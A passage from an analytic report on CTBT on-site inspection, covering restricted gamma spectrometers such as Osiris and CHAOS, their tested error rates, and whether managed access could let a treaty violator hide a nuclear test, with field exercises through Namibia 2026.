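Full automation avoids showing anyone a spectrum, but it brings back the risk of unnoticed mistakes. Britton and Davies ran a commercial peak-search program on 250 spectra of fresh fission products. Every sample needed some correction by hand, and the program badly misfitted or completely missed major peaks in about 10 per cent of the spectra. An inspector without access to the spectrum could not have made those corrections.

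CHAOS deals with this by analysing the same sample in several independent ways. It was designed around two germanium detectors, which work best facing each other with the sample close between them. Many isotopes emit two or more gamma rays almost simultaneously in a single decay. Caesium-134, for example, often emits one at 605 keV and another at 796 keV. If the two detectors each record one of these rays at the same moment, the pair is much stronger evidence of caesium-134 than either ray alone.

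Such pairs make it safer for a restricted instrument to rely on narrow windows. An unlisted isotope may emit a gamma ray near 605 keV, but it's unlikely to emit another near 796 keV in the same decay. The software can therefore discard everything except the expected pairs and still identify a listed isotope with confidence. Requiring a pair also removes most of the natural background.

Fourteen of the 17 isotopes produce usable pairs. Caesium-137 does not, because it emits only one useful gamma ray. For isotopes like this, CHAOS can instead keep only the counts that arrive in one detector while the other records nothing.

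The system runs four parallel analyses, one each of the full spectrum, the windows, the pairs, and the gamma rays that arrive alone. It reports each relevant isotope with a confidence score based on how well the analyses agree. If a hidden peak distorts the ordinary spectrum, the analysis of the pairs will probably give a different amount, and the inspector can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong without learning what it is.

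Counting pairs records fewer decays, because both detectors have to record a gamma ray from the same decay. If each detector fully records 5 per cent of the gamma rays from a sample, one detector records a particular gamma ray about once in 20 decays, but the two together record a particular pair only about once in 200. Weak samples therefore need longer measurements. The sample also has to fit between the detectors, so the method suits a field laboratory at the inspectors' base but would not work for surveying open ground.

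### What "zero information" means

Britton's conference summary for the same talk, *CHAOS during an OSI* (2019), states that the restricted mode measures only the 17 isotopes, "with zero information recorded regarding other radionuclides". But according to the slides, the electronics unit holds the energy and arrival time of every detected gamma ray in memory that is erased when the power goes off. It sorts these data into both full and restricted spectra, and it encrypts its internal storage.

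The claim is therefore best understood as describing what the system keeps or releases. Information about other isotopes enters the unit, at least briefly, because the software needs it for the full-spectrum analysis. CHAOS resembles Osiris in this respect, although CHAOS also uses windows.

The CHAOS unit's main advantage for a host is that it does all the processing inside one box. Osiris sends the full spectrum to a notebook running Windows, whose code no host can fully inspect. The CHAOS unit releases only filtered results, and Britton and Davies say nobody can change its software once it is loaded. They describe the code as open source and list about 18,700 lines, not counting external libraries. A competent team could read that much in the months before an inspection, but not in the few hours at the point of entry.

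The box might also be cheap enough to leave with the host. Any data still in it would then stay there too, which would eliminate the risk of the data leaving the site in the box, whereas encryption only reduces it. The Secretariat might hesitate, since the host could then take the box apart and look for ways to fool the next one.

The box accepts signals from any commercial germanium detector with a suitable output. The unfiltered signal therefore still has to travel along a cable from the detector to the box, and anyone able to tap that cable would get all the data.

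What inspectors see can be adjusted before the inspection, from complete spectra with the fitted peaks to a traffic light that shows only whether a relevant isotope is present. The traffic light would satisfy even a strict reading of "presence or absence". Osiris has no equivalent among its published features.

### Using a blunter detector

A host could avoid much of this complexity by insisting on a detector that can't resolve fine detail, and sodium iodide is the obvious choice. The crystal itself would then limit the detail, and no hidden program could remove that limit. Cadmium zinc telluride gives sharper peaks than sodium iodide, but Kreek and colleagues noted that it recorded too few gamma rays above about 300 keV to be of much use at the time.

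A low-resolution detector, such as one made of sodium iodide, would blur relevant and irrelevant peaks alike. Inspectors could not separate the zirconium-95 and niobium-95 peaks they need to date an explosion. The host would be only partly protected, because sodium iodide can't resolve the crowded plutonium peaks that distinguish weapons-grade material but can, under good conditions, measure uranium enrichment. A host with an enrichment plant would still need software to hide the uranium peaks.

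Caffrey and colleagues point out that germanium detectors need filtering most and are also the easiest to filter. Their sharp peaks reveal more, but also let the software separate a listed isotope from its neighbours and discard the rest. When two peaks merge into one broad hump, no filter can cleanly remove just one of them.

The two kinds of detector can also work together. Jenkins, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Multi-Detector System for Identification of Low-Activity CTBT-Relevant Radionuclides*, added sodium iodide detectors to a coincidence system at the UK's treaty laboratory. The sodium iodide helps to catch more of the partner gamma rays, and the system can select the sodium iodide counts that arrive when a germanium detector records one precisely chosen energy. With a cobalt-60 source, the share of coincidence counts that fell in the useful peaks rose from about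 0.2 with germanium alone to more than 0.4 with both materials. The system was meant to detect weaker samples, but the same arrangement could make up for some of the counts that a restricted system loses by accepting only pairs.

### What the CTBTO's inspectors use now

The CTBTO currently uses both kinds of detector in turn. *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality* (Nadalut, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes equipment that the Secretariat improved after exercises in 2023 and 2024. Inspectors first survey from the air and on the ground with low-resolution scintillation detectors, the family that includes sodium iodide. They then take portable germanium detectors to places that need a closer look. The germanium detectors run on batteries, need no liquid nitrogen, and can be ready to measure within 24 hours of deployment. Samples go to a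 field laboratory inside the inspection area.

In September 2025 Nadalut and colleagues declared all of this equipment operational and ready for the next full field exercise, planned for Namibia in 2026, so it will probably be used there. They do not mention Osiris, CHAOS or any other measurement restriction, so it is unclear whether the germanium detectors restrict what inspectors see. Because the treaty makes the restriction optional for the host, the Secretariat could train inspectors on ordinary spectrometers and fit a filter only when a host asks for one. Inspectors trained that way would have little practice working from bars or a traffic light.

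## How well restricted spectrometers detect test debris

An inspector who sees only 17 bars depends on the software to identify correctly which of the listed isotopes are present. Most published evidence on how well restricted instruments do this comes from tests of Osiris, run by the team that built it. In the main test, the software agreed with a human expert about the listed isotopes more than 95 per cent of the time. That rate is good for one isotope but less reassuring for a display of 17 that inspectors will read many times in one inspection.

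### The test spectra

The team first measured real fission products in seven samples of experimental uranium fuel that had cooled for 6 to 24 months after leaving the Idaho test reactor. The samples were fairly easy to analyse because the peaks were very strong and shielding kept out most of the natural background.

Spectra of explosion debris were harder to obtain. The United States and most other countries stopped testing in the atmosphere before germanium detectors were available, and Caffrey and colleagues know of no high-resolution gamma spectra from nuclear tests. Two other US laboratories, Livermore and Pacific Northwest, therefore made synthetic ones. According to Warren and Milbrath's *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Measurement Restriction Testing* (2017), the laboratories agreed on a set of scenarios and then worked independently. They used real measurements where they could,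 but often needed computer simulations to combine the fission products with natural background.

| Scenario | When inspectors measure | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Underground explosion, strong release including particles | Weeks later | Yes |
| Underground explosion, weak release with few particles | 1–2 weeks later | Yes |
| Underground explosion, weak release with few particles | 1–2 years later | Yes |
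| Underground explosion, gas leak only | Weeks later | Yes |
| Debris from old tests | Decades later | No |
| Reactor accident releasing mostly volatile elements, as at Fukushima | Not given | No |
| Reactor accident releasing core material, as at Chernobyl | Not given | No |
| Waste site for reprocessed fuel | Not given | No |
| Waste site for industrial or medical isotopes | Not given | No |

The gas-only case belongs in a test of particle measurements because some fission gases decay into solids. Xenon-137, for example, turns into caesium-137 within minutes.

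The number of synthetic spectra is not entirely clear. In 2015 Caffrey and colleagues gave it as 100 in one place and 130 in another, and said that they had tested Osiris on 107 spectra in all. Seven fuel spectra and 100 synthetic ones make 107, and both later reports give 100, so the other 30 probably did not count towards the scores. The 2018 report lists only eight scenarios, leaving out the isotope-production waste, which is probably the innocent case that looks most like a test.

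### Scored against an expert

An experienced spectroscopist analysed each full spectrum with an interactive program called Gauss XI. Osiris then analysed the same spectrum automatically, and a third program compared the results. An isotope counted as a true positive if both analyses had found it, and as a false positive if only Osiris had.

| Type of isotope | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|
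| The 17 listed isotopes | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Other fission products | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Other radioactive isotopes | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Natural background | 83.5% | 89.7% |

Osiris therefore missed 1.9 per cent of the listed isotopes that the expert found and reported 3.8 per cent of those the expert did not find. It did worse on natural isotopes, partly because it confused them with fission products. In the fuel that had cooled for 24 months, it labelled a strong caesium-134 peak at 563 keV as actinium-228, a natural isotope with a peak at almost the same energy. That mistake did not hide the caesium, because the caesium-134 bar depends on a different peak.

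These scores measure agreement with the expert, who could also be wrong. Osiris and Gauss XI use the same code to find and fit peaks, so an error in that code could affect both. Osiris also used energy calibrations the expert had prepared, so the test could not reveal mistakes in its automatic calibration.

In the 24-month fuel, for example, both analyses wrongly assigned a small peak at 424 keV to barium-140. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.8 days, so none would remain after two years, or 57 half-lives. The comparison program nevertheless counted the identification as a true positive.

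Caffrey and colleagues also compared the sizes of the peaks. For the listed isotopes, the Osiris and expert analyses agreed to within 5 per cent on 90.8 per cent of peaks. In the 24-month fuel, they differed by 0.1 per cent on the main caesium-137 peak, which had more than five million counts. The supposed barium peak had 4,696 counts in the Osiris analysis and 7,273 in the expert's.

Errors of a few per cent would have little effect on the calculated date of an explosion. If the ratio of niobium-95 to zirconium-95 is wrong by 5 per cent, the date shifts by less than two days for month-old debris and about four days for two-month-old debris. Reporting an isotope that is not there could do much more harm.

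### What the error rates mean

Suppose an inspector measures clean ground, where all 17 isotopes are absent, and each has a 3.8 per cent chance of appearing anyway. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.962¹⁷ = 0.48

or about 48 per cent. The chance of two or more is about 13 per cent. On average, each display would contain 0.65 false reports.

These figures are a rough guide, partly because Caffrey and colleagues' worked example counts individual peaks, and many isotopes have several. The published totals also combine all the scenarios, so they do not show whether Osiris did worse on faint debris than on strong debris.

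Even a low false-positive rate can make most detections wrong when most places are clean. If inspectors took readings at 100 places and only one had zirconium-95, they would probably detect it there, but they would also expect about four false reports from the other 99. About four out of five reports would then be wrong. If the inspectors also required niobium-95, which builds up as zirconium-95 decays, they would expect a false report only about once in 700 clean readings, assuming errors for the two isotopes are independent.

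But the errors are probably not independent. All the peaks share one energy scale, so a bad calibration can create several false reports at once. A crowded spectrum also gives the software more chances to confuse one peak with another. For the same average number of errors, clustering would leave more displays without any and put more in the rest. If false reports always came in groups of five, for instance, only 13 per cent of displays would have any, but those displays would look much more like fission debris.

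Random noise can explain only a small part of the 3.8 per cent. Chance fluctuations should reach Osiris's detection threshold only about once in 740 attempts, and the measured rate is almost 30 times higher. Some of these reports may be faint but real peaks that the expert rejected. Others probably have a lasting cause, such as a neighbouring peak from a hidden isotope. Measuring again would usually remove a false report caused by noise but could reproduce one caused by a neighbouring peak.

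Hiding the spectrum therefore matters even if the software is usually right. An inspector with the full spectrum can look at the shape of a doubtful peak and check whether an unlisted isotope explains it. With Osiris, the inspector can still open an isotope's information window and check its other peaks, but not for isotopes that the software identifies from a single peak, such as caesium-137, niobium-95 and cerium-141. A traffic light that showed only "relevant" or "not relevant" would remove this check for every isotope.

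Missing an isotope is less of a problem when debris is fresh. If 13 listed isotopes are detectable and each has a 1.9 per cent chance of being missed, Osiris will miss at least one about 22 per cent of the time, but the inspector will still have plenty of evidence. A miss is more serious when only one or two isotopes are detectable, as might happen long after a small release.

### Two errors that look like fresh fission

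False reports of short-lived isotopes are the worst for a host, because they suggest a recent explosion. The 0.9 per cent calibration error would make a spectrometer mistake caesium-137 for iodine-132, which is short-lived.

Ordinary drift in the energy scale is unlikely to cause this mistake, which needs a shift of about 6 keV. In month-long outdoor tests, in Idaho in winter and Washington state in summer, the scale stayed within 0.113 keV. It moved by no more than 0.23 keV when Caffrey and colleagues varied the temperature between −12 and 50 °C. A calibration that matched the wrong peaks is a more plausible cause.

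An inspector could notice the error in several ways. The same 0.9 per cent error would move the natural potassium-40 peak by 13 keV, so the potassium bar should stop rising. If iodine-132 were present, it should also produce a second strong peak at 773 keV, and the tellurium bar should rise with the iodine bar, because without tellurium the iodine-132 would have vanished within a day or two.

The other error happened in the test itself, when Osiris labelled an antimony-125 peak in the 24-month fuel as iodine-132. This mistake would not have raised the iodine bar, and the 2019 instructions for checking a new Osiris confirm this for the later software. According to Caffrey and colleagues, the display for this fuel should show seven isotopes, which do not include iodine-132 or barium-140. The filter uses only certain peaks, so it kept both wrong labels from the inspector.

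The scoring was less careful. The comparison program matched peaks by energy. It recorded that both analyses had found iodine-132 and counted this in Osiris's favour, even though the expert had identified the peak as antimony-125.

### Comparing Osiris with separate software

A review committee suggested in 2015 that the team repeat the comparison with a commercial program, and ORTEC, the manufacturer, later made the same request. The team used ORTEC's GammaVision as a check from outside the Gauss family of programs. It ran both programs on the 100 synthetic spectra but had to calibrate GammaVision's energy scale by hand.

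The two programs found the same number of listed isotopes in 57 spectra. Osiris found more in 38 and fewer in five. In three of those five, the isotope it missed was rhodium-106, which Osiris is designed not to report when strong iodine-132 peaks are present. When both programs found an isotope, the peak areas Osiris measured were on average 3 per cent smaller.

Caffrey and colleagues conclude that Osiris is slightly more sensitive. That is plausible, but they compared the programs with each other and not with the known contents of the spectra, so some of the extra isotopes could be false positives. The programs can also find the same number of isotopes but disagree on which ones are present. In one spectrum, each program found 14 isotopes, but the combined list has 15 because each found one that the other missed.

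Two spectra gave conflicting results. In one, a simulated accident like Chernobyl, Osiris reported 13 isotopes and GammaVision only eight. The five additional isotopes were barium-140, lanthanum-140, cerium-144, zirconium-95 and niobium-95, which are all expected in such a release, so Osiris was probably right.

In another spectrum, Osiris reported only caesium-137 and neodymium-147. GammaVision found just one of the two, presumably the caesium. Neodymium-147 would point to recent fission, but recent fission should also leave lanthanum-140. When the team measured a commercial source of mixed fission products, lanthanum's peak at 487 keV had nearly 14 times as many counts as neodymium's at 531 keV. The neodymium detection was probably a false positive, because neodymium is unlikely to be visible when lanthanum is not.

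### Tests with known sources

A known radioactive source is a better standard for checking the spectrometer's results than another program. For almost a year, the team measured a source of mixed fission products nearly every day. As the activity of six isotopes fell by a factor of about a thousand, the results followed the decay curves calculated from their half-lives. In a separate test with a caesium-137 source of known strength, one Osiris unit was correct to within 1 per cent on average and the other to within about 3 per cent.

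In the 2017 field test in Nevada, Osiris detected the source's zirconium-95 and niobium-95 at both locations, although natural and leftover radiation was 15 times stronger at one than at the other. The six-month-old source probably also contained cerium-144, but the team does not list it as detected. Cerium-144 emits its main gamma ray in only 11 per cent of decays, so strong background radiation can hide it more easily. A compact source directly below the detector is also easier to detect than the same activity spread thinly over the ground.

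In one laboratory measurement, Osiris clearly missed molybdenum-99. After counting a fresh source for nearly 11 hours, it reported 167 becquerels (decays per second) of technetium-99m but no molybdenum-99. Technetium-99m has a half-life of only six hours, so the molybdenum-99 that produces it must have been present at a similar activity.

The printed summary in Caffrey and colleagues gives the smallest detectable amount of molybdenum-99 in that measurement as 3.3 becquerels, about a fiftieth of the amount the software had missed. That limit cannot be right, because the statistical uncertainty in the molybdenum peak alone corresponds to about 60 becquerels, judging by a nearby zirconium peak. The calculation may have ignored the background beneath the peak. An inspector who noticed the technetium could work out that molybdenum was there, but for an isotope without such a companion, a detection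 limit that was too low would make an empty bar look like much stronger evidence of absence than it was.

The known source also provided a small test of what Osiris hides. *System Tests of OSIRIS* (Caffrey, Alston and colleagues, 2017) shows a spectrum with a weak peak at 1,001 keV from the uranium-238 decay chain, which the filtered display omitted. That is encouraging for a host, but hiding strong uranium-235 and plutonium-239 sources would be a much harder test.

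### Losses from a blunter detector

The Osiris tests all used germanium detectors. In *Evaluation of gamma-spectrometry equipment for on-site inspection*, Burnett, Mueller and Milbrath (2017) modelled the mixture of isotopes one week and one year after a nuclear explosion and simulated how four types of detector would record it. At both times, only germanium detectors could distinguish the isotopes.

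The widths of the peaks explain why. The values below are typical of each type of detector and do not come from the simulation.

| Detector | Resolution class | Typical peak width at 662 keV | Can it separate caesium-137 from iodine-132, 6 keV away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | High | About 2 keV | Yes |
| Cadmium zinc telluride | Medium | About 10 keV | Not reliably |
| Lanthanum bromide | Low | About 20 keV | No |
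| Sodium iodide | Low | About 45 keV | No |

Waiting for the short-lived isotopes to decay simplifies the spectrum, but some peaks still overlap. After a year, iodine-132 has gone, but zirconium-95 and niobium-95 still have peaks only 9 keV apart. The rhodium-106 peak at 622 keV is 40 keV from the caesium-137 peak, a gap still smaller than the width of a sodium iodide peak.

A low-resolution detector such as sodium iodide therefore loses evidence before any software or expert can look at it, because nobody can separate peaks that have merged in its spectrum. Osiris keeps the detail that germanium provides, so its test against the expert mainly measures what automatic analysis loses. A person using the same kind of detector could find the 1.9 per cent of listed isotopes that Osiris missed. If the instrument saves the encrypted spectrum and both sides agree to open the file, an expert can still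 recover that evidence later.

Where and how inspectors measure also affects what they can find, with or without a restriction. *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* uses data from the 2014 exercise in Jordan, which simulated the aftermath of an underground explosion of 0.5 to 2 kilotons. It compares measurements over open ground with laboratory measurements of soil samples for the 17 isotopes, and treats the laboratory measurements as more sensitive. An isotope too faint to appear on a field display may therefore still be detected in a soil sample at the laboratory.

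None of the Osiris reports measures how hiding the spectrum affects an inspector's judgement. The scores concern isotopes, but an inspector has to decide whether those isotopes came from an explosion, a reactor or a medical isotope plant. The synthetic spectra would make this fairly easy to test. One group of trained inspectors could see the bars and another the full spectra, and both could try to identify which of the nine scenarios they were looking at.

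## Whether host protections would let a violator escape

Even a perfect spectrometer is useless if the host can keep it away from the debris. Critics of the treaty have argued that managed access gives a violator a lawful way to do this. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. The evidence of a test will lie where the host may restrict access.
2. Nothing that inspectors do elsewhere will reveal it.
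3. Innocent hosts also refuse access, so a refusal proves nothing.
4. A violator can therefore use its rights under the treaty to escape.

The conclusion depends on all three steps before it. The first two are mostly about physics, and the third is about how governments behave.

### Who makes the argument

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Eight months later Jon Kyl, a Republican senator who had spoken against it in the debate, explained why in *Senator Kyl Speech Opposing CTBT* (Kyl 2000). He objected that a state could designate up to 50 square kilometres as "off-limits to inspections", and compared this to Iraq's efforts to keep UN inspectors out of its "presidential palaces".

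In the debate itself, leading opponents put more weight on other objections. In his opening speech, in the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October, Kyl called the treaty "totally unverifiable" because a state could test at a very low yield or muffle the blast in a cavity. He did not mention inspections. Senator James Inhofe did, in the Congressional Record for 13 October, but he worried that an inspection might not be approved at all. "Onsite inspections are not assured," he said, because the Executive Council must first vote for one.

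Kyl later combined the two complaints. According to BASIC's *Senator Kyl and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, he argued that most of the Council would be unfriendly to the United States, and that the host could bar the inspectors anyway. (BASIC is a British-American security think tank.)

Some critics preferred the inspection protocols of two earlier US–Soviet treaties on underground explosions, which the Senate had approved by 98 votes to 0. Testimony from 1999, published by FAS, praises those protocols. But under those treaties, inspectors went to explosions that the other side had announced in advance, so the protocols' success is weak evidence about whether inspectors could find a test that a state was hiding.

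### What a host can put out of reach

Kyl's phrase "off-limits" overstates the host's rights. Inspectors may work at the boundary of a restricted-access site, look at its open ground and send a few people in if they show that they need to. He was more accurate about the host's power, since even the US government's analysis of the Protocol, *On-Site Inspections*, accepts that the host has the final say.

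The comparison with Iraq is also inexact, but the difference strengthens Kyl's argument. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to give inspectors unconditional access, so Iraq broke its obligations whenever it shut them out. A test-ban host could keep inspectors out of a site without breaking its obligations, provided it had made every reasonable effort to offer an alternative.

Whether such a refusal would hide a test depends on how far the evidence spreads. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimates that inspectors could still bring equipment to within 1,000 metres of the point above the explosion, because no restricted-access site may exceed 4 square kilometres. It expects that to be close enough to collect gas, carry out geophysical surveys and drill at a slant into the cavity left by the explosion.

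The committee added that a violator's restricted-access sites could make the inspectors' job easier by showing them the most interesting places to sample. This would work well against a careless violator, but a careful one could declare twelve sites of 4 square kilometres each, with one over the test and the other eleven as decoys. The sites would still narrow the search considerably, from 1,000 square kilometres to 48. Inspectors might also have to learn the sites' locations one at a time, since the host need not mark a site until they ask to enter it. Alternatively, the violator could leave the test location open and trust that the explosion was deep enough to leave no evidence on the surface.

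### What inspectors could find from outside

Aftershocks are the easiest evidence to collect from outside, but they do not show that an explosion was nuclear. To establish that, the committee relied mainly on radioactive xenon and argon, which can seep to the surface for months. It judged that an inspection would probably detect these gases within 150 days of a one-kiloton explosion. The longest permitted inspection, which ends 130 days after approval, would fit within that period if the request came within two weeks of the explosion.

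However, the gases decay at different rates. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5 days, xenon-131m about 12 and argon-37 about 35. After 150 days, around 5 per cent of the argon-37 remains but only about 0.02 per cent of the xenon-131m. Inspectors would therefore depend mostly on argon-37 late in an inspection. Argon-37 forms from calcium, so a state planning to cheat could look for rock that contains little calcium.

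Delay alone would help a violator. If the host spent four weeks negotiating over where the team could take gas samples, the xenon-133 would decay to about a fortieth of its original amount, though more than half of the argon-37 would remain. The host could do this without refusing a request, and each round of talks might look reasonable on its own.

North Korea's first two nuclear tests show how much the release of gas can vary. A monitoring station in Canada detected xenon-133 about two weeks after the test of October 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. After the larger test of May 2009, nobody reported any radioactive gas or particles. The committee suggested that small tests may be harder to contain than large ones, because a larger explosion can more easily compress the surrounding rock into a tight seal. The 2009 test shows that a state can keep most of the gas in, at least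 for a while. But the negative readings came from distant stations, so a team on the mountain might still have found some.

Inspectors could in principle reach a cavity beneath a restricted-access site by drilling at a slant from outside, but the angle would be awkward. For a cavity 200 metres down and 1,000 metres inside the boundary, the borehole would have to run for about 1,020 metres at only 11 degrees below the horizontal. A deeper explosion would allow a steeper, easier angle. The committee thought drillers would need to know the explosion's position to within about 100 metres. A host could also argue that drilling underneath the site counts as access to it.

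Restricting the spectrometer would do less to hide a violation than restricting where inspectors may take measurements, since Osiris missed few of the listed isotopes in its main test. The bigger risk is that no debris reaches the places where they may measure it.

The committee's formal finding is that an inspection would have "a high likelihood" of detecting evidence of any explosion above about 0.1 kilotons (100 tonnes of TNT), provided that the event has been located precisely enough in advance and the inspection takes place "without hindrance". Hindrance is what the sceptics are worried about, so the finding does not answer them. The committee's reply to them is its point about 1,000 metres, which it makes in a few sentences and does not support with a calculation for different kinds of rock.

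The committee expected inspections to be much less effective below 100 tonnes. The sceptics are right that a violator could escape at these yields, but managed access would not be the main reason. Kyl was especially concerned about hydronuclear tests, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of conventional explosive. Inspectors might find no trace of such a test even with access to every building on the base.

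Host protections therefore matter most for somewhat larger tests, from perhaps 100 to 500 tonnes. The monitoring network cannot reliably identify an explosion of that size as consistent with a nuclear test, but an inspection with good access probably could. The committee noted that if the United States had enough evidence to request an inspection, it would probably already know from its own intelligence whether there had been a nuclear explosion. Other Council members may not have such intelligence, or may not trust what the United States shares, and would need the inspectors' findings.

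### How much a refusal should count

If a host refuses to let inspectors into the radar base with aftershocks beneath it, the Council learns something from the refusal unless innocent hosts and violators refuse equally often. The sceptics say it learns nothing because an innocent host might have refused too, but that doesn't show that the two refuse equally often.

The probability of a violation after a refusal is

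P = *pv* / (*pv* + (1 − *p*)*i*)

where *p* is the probability of a violation beforehand, *v* is the share of violators that refuse access and *i* is the share of innocent hosts that refuse. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative, since nobody has ever carried out a real inspection from which to estimate them.

Suppose the initial probability of a violation is 50 per cent, and that violators refuse 80 per cent of the time and innocent hosts 20 per cent. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80 per cent. If innocent hosts refuse 60 per cent of the time, it rises only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57 per cent.

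Violators behave the same way in both cases. Refusal is weaker evidence of a violation in the second because innocent hosts commonly refuse too, and each host that restricts more than it needs to makes the next violator's refusal slightly less suspicious. Openness is also weaker evidence of innocence in the second case. Letting inspectors in lowers the probability of a violation from 50 to 20 per cent in the first case, before they measure anything, but only to 33 per cent in the second, so an innocent host has less reason to take the risk.

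Governments plan to use these protections. According to *On-Site Inspections*, the United States would decide case by case how best to use managed access to protect its national security. Although US senators complained about foreign refusals, the United States therefore expects to restrict access itself, and many of its reasons would be innocent.

The duty to offer alternative means makes up for some of this loss. Suppose that, after refusing entry, innocent hosts offer an alternative that satisfies the team 90 per cent of the time, and violators do so 30 per cent of the time. Starting again from even odds, the probability of a violation becomes:

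| What the host does | If 20% of innocent hosts refuse entry | If 60% of innocent hosts refuse entry |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses entry | 80% | 57% |
| Refuses entry but offers a satisfactory alternative | 57% | 31% |
| Refuses entry and offers no satisfactory alternative | 97% | 90% |

Even where refusals are routine, a host that also fails to provide any satisfactory alternative looks very suspicious. The weakest assumption is that a violator could provide one only 30 per cent of the time. A violator might offer an alternative that looks good but reveals nothing, such as gas that its own soldiers have collected in the wrong place. If violators could do that most of the time, a satisfactory alternative would be much less reassuring. Inspectors should therefore care more about whether they can check an alternative than about how generous it sounds.

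It also matters where the host refuses access. If an innocent host restricts 50 square kilometres out of 1,000, and its secrets have nothing to do with the event, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the aftershocks will lie beneath one of its restricted sites. If violators restrict the ground above the aftershocks 80 per cent of the time, a restriction there raises the probability of a violation from 50 to 94 per cent. In an inspection area of 100 square kilometres, where the host may restrict half the ground, the probability would rise only to 62 per cent. The cap on restricted land therefore makes a refusal above the aftershocks stronger evidence of a violation, especially in a large inspection area.

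The 5 per cent figure is probably too low, because it assumes that secret sites are scattered at random. Armed forces tend to dig tunnels in remote mountains, and tunnelling can itself cause small tremors. Even so, the Council should give much more weight to a refusal of access above the aftershocks than to one 20 kilometres away.

The third step of the sceptics' argument is therefore wrong as it stands, although a refusal can never prove a violation. It is still unclear what governments would do if a violation seemed 80 or 90 per cent likely. The treaty does not set a probability at which the Council must act. Kyl expected governments to ignore it, and listed earlier violations that he thought had gone unpunished. One of his examples is more mixed than he suggested, because the Soviet Union eventually admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed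 to dismantle it.

This political worry is probably the hardest part of the sceptics' case to answer. A violator would only have to leave enough doubt for friendly governments to avoid taking a position.

### What teams have rehearsed

Field exercises offer some practical evidence about the physical side of the argument. The CTBTO has held three large ones, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Two of its staff, Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list the techniques that teams used in the first two and those that the organisation expected to have ready for the third. These are the ones that matter most when a host restricts access:

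| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | Full, with 30 stations | Full, with 50 stations | Fully available |
| Gamma measurement | Limited; contributed equipment did not meet the specifications | Full, with states' support | Fully available |
| Xenon measurement | Not used | Full or partial, with states' support | Fully available |
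| Argon-37 measurement | Demonstration only | Full or partial, with states' support | Off-site analysis; field equipment still in development |
| Active seismic surveys | Not used | Partial, with states' support | Fully available, with a contractor's source |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | A concept only |

As the National Research Council describes the exercise at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, mock inspectors had to negotiate access with a mock host and work within the treaty's constraints. But the exercise did not follow the timetable of a real inspection, so it could not show how much evidence a host might destroy by delay. It also revealed a long list of weaknesses, including communications, deep geophysical surveys, multi-spectral imaging, and the sampling and analysis of noble gases. The last weakness matters because the committee's reply to the sceptics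 relies heavily on noble gas detection, which as of 2012 no team had used in a full exercise.

The CTBTO then rehearsed parts of an inspection separately. Its two exercises in 2012 covered preparation, arrival and departure. They tested whether a team could reach the inspection area properly equipped, a stage that a host could also exploit, but not whether the team could find something the host was hiding.

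The exercise in Jordan was a much fuller test. Timothy Oleson's 2015 magazine article *On-Site Inspections* describes more than 200 people with 150 tons of equipment searching 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for five weeks. To build the scenario, the planners worked out how a real test would appear to the monitoring network, then set up matching conditions on the ground. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said afterwards that the exercise had brought inspections up to the same high level as the rest of the verification system.

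The list of techniques supports part of that claim. The team could measure both xenon and argon, which the team in Kazakhstan could not, and it had 20 more seismic stations. But its gamma, xenon and argon measurements relied on equipment and other support from signatory states. A real team would have to set out within days, so a state's promise to lend an instrument would help little unless the instrument was already tested and packed.

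Neither Oleson's article nor the list of techniques records which places the host team in Jordan closed, what it offered instead, or whether a refusal ever kept the inspectors from the planted evidence. Those details would be the most useful for judging the argument that host protections would let a violator escape. A technique can count as "fully played" even if the host let the inspectors use it wherever they liked.

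Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper on CTBTO Integrated Field* summarizes a 2025 research paper comparing the two exercises. According to the summary, the paper concentrates on broader lessons, and its recommendations include better logistics and data integration, more training in different regions and more public outreach. Better data integration could help a team working around restricted-access sites, because the team would have to combine weak clues from several places.

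### Namibia, October and November 2026

The third exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The planners put the point of entry at the port of Walvis Bay and the inspectors' base in nearby Swakopmund. Hartman reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) that teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted.

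The land itself made the search harder. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an area of desert and dry riverbeds, stretching from the Khan Mine to the Rössing uranium mine and the Valencia uranium project, where the soil is naturally rich in uranium. Such soil can produce misleading spectrometer readings. Mines complicate the search for other clues because they contain tunnels, buried metal and disturbed ground, and their blasting shakes the rock. A host team could plausibly cite safety or commercial secrecy to keep inspectors out of a mine.

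But the exercise used no nuclear material, and its organisers generated the scenario data artificially. The inspectors' instruments could therefore detect real uranium in the soil but no fresh fission products. The Namibia exercise could show whether natural uranium set off false alarms, but not how faint a trace of fission products the team could detect.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, explained the roles in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), published four days before the exercise ended. One group played the inspection team, others played the inspected state, and some participants represented the states requesting the inspection. An international group of experts had written the scenario and placed physical evidence around the area. The participants came from more than 60 countries,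 including Russia.

The press does not appear to have reported any findings from Namibia by early December 2026. The CTBTO had external evaluators there, so a fuller account may follow. That account would help answer whether host protections let a violator escape only if it covered what the host team restricted and how the inspectors worked around those restrictions, as well as which instruments worked.

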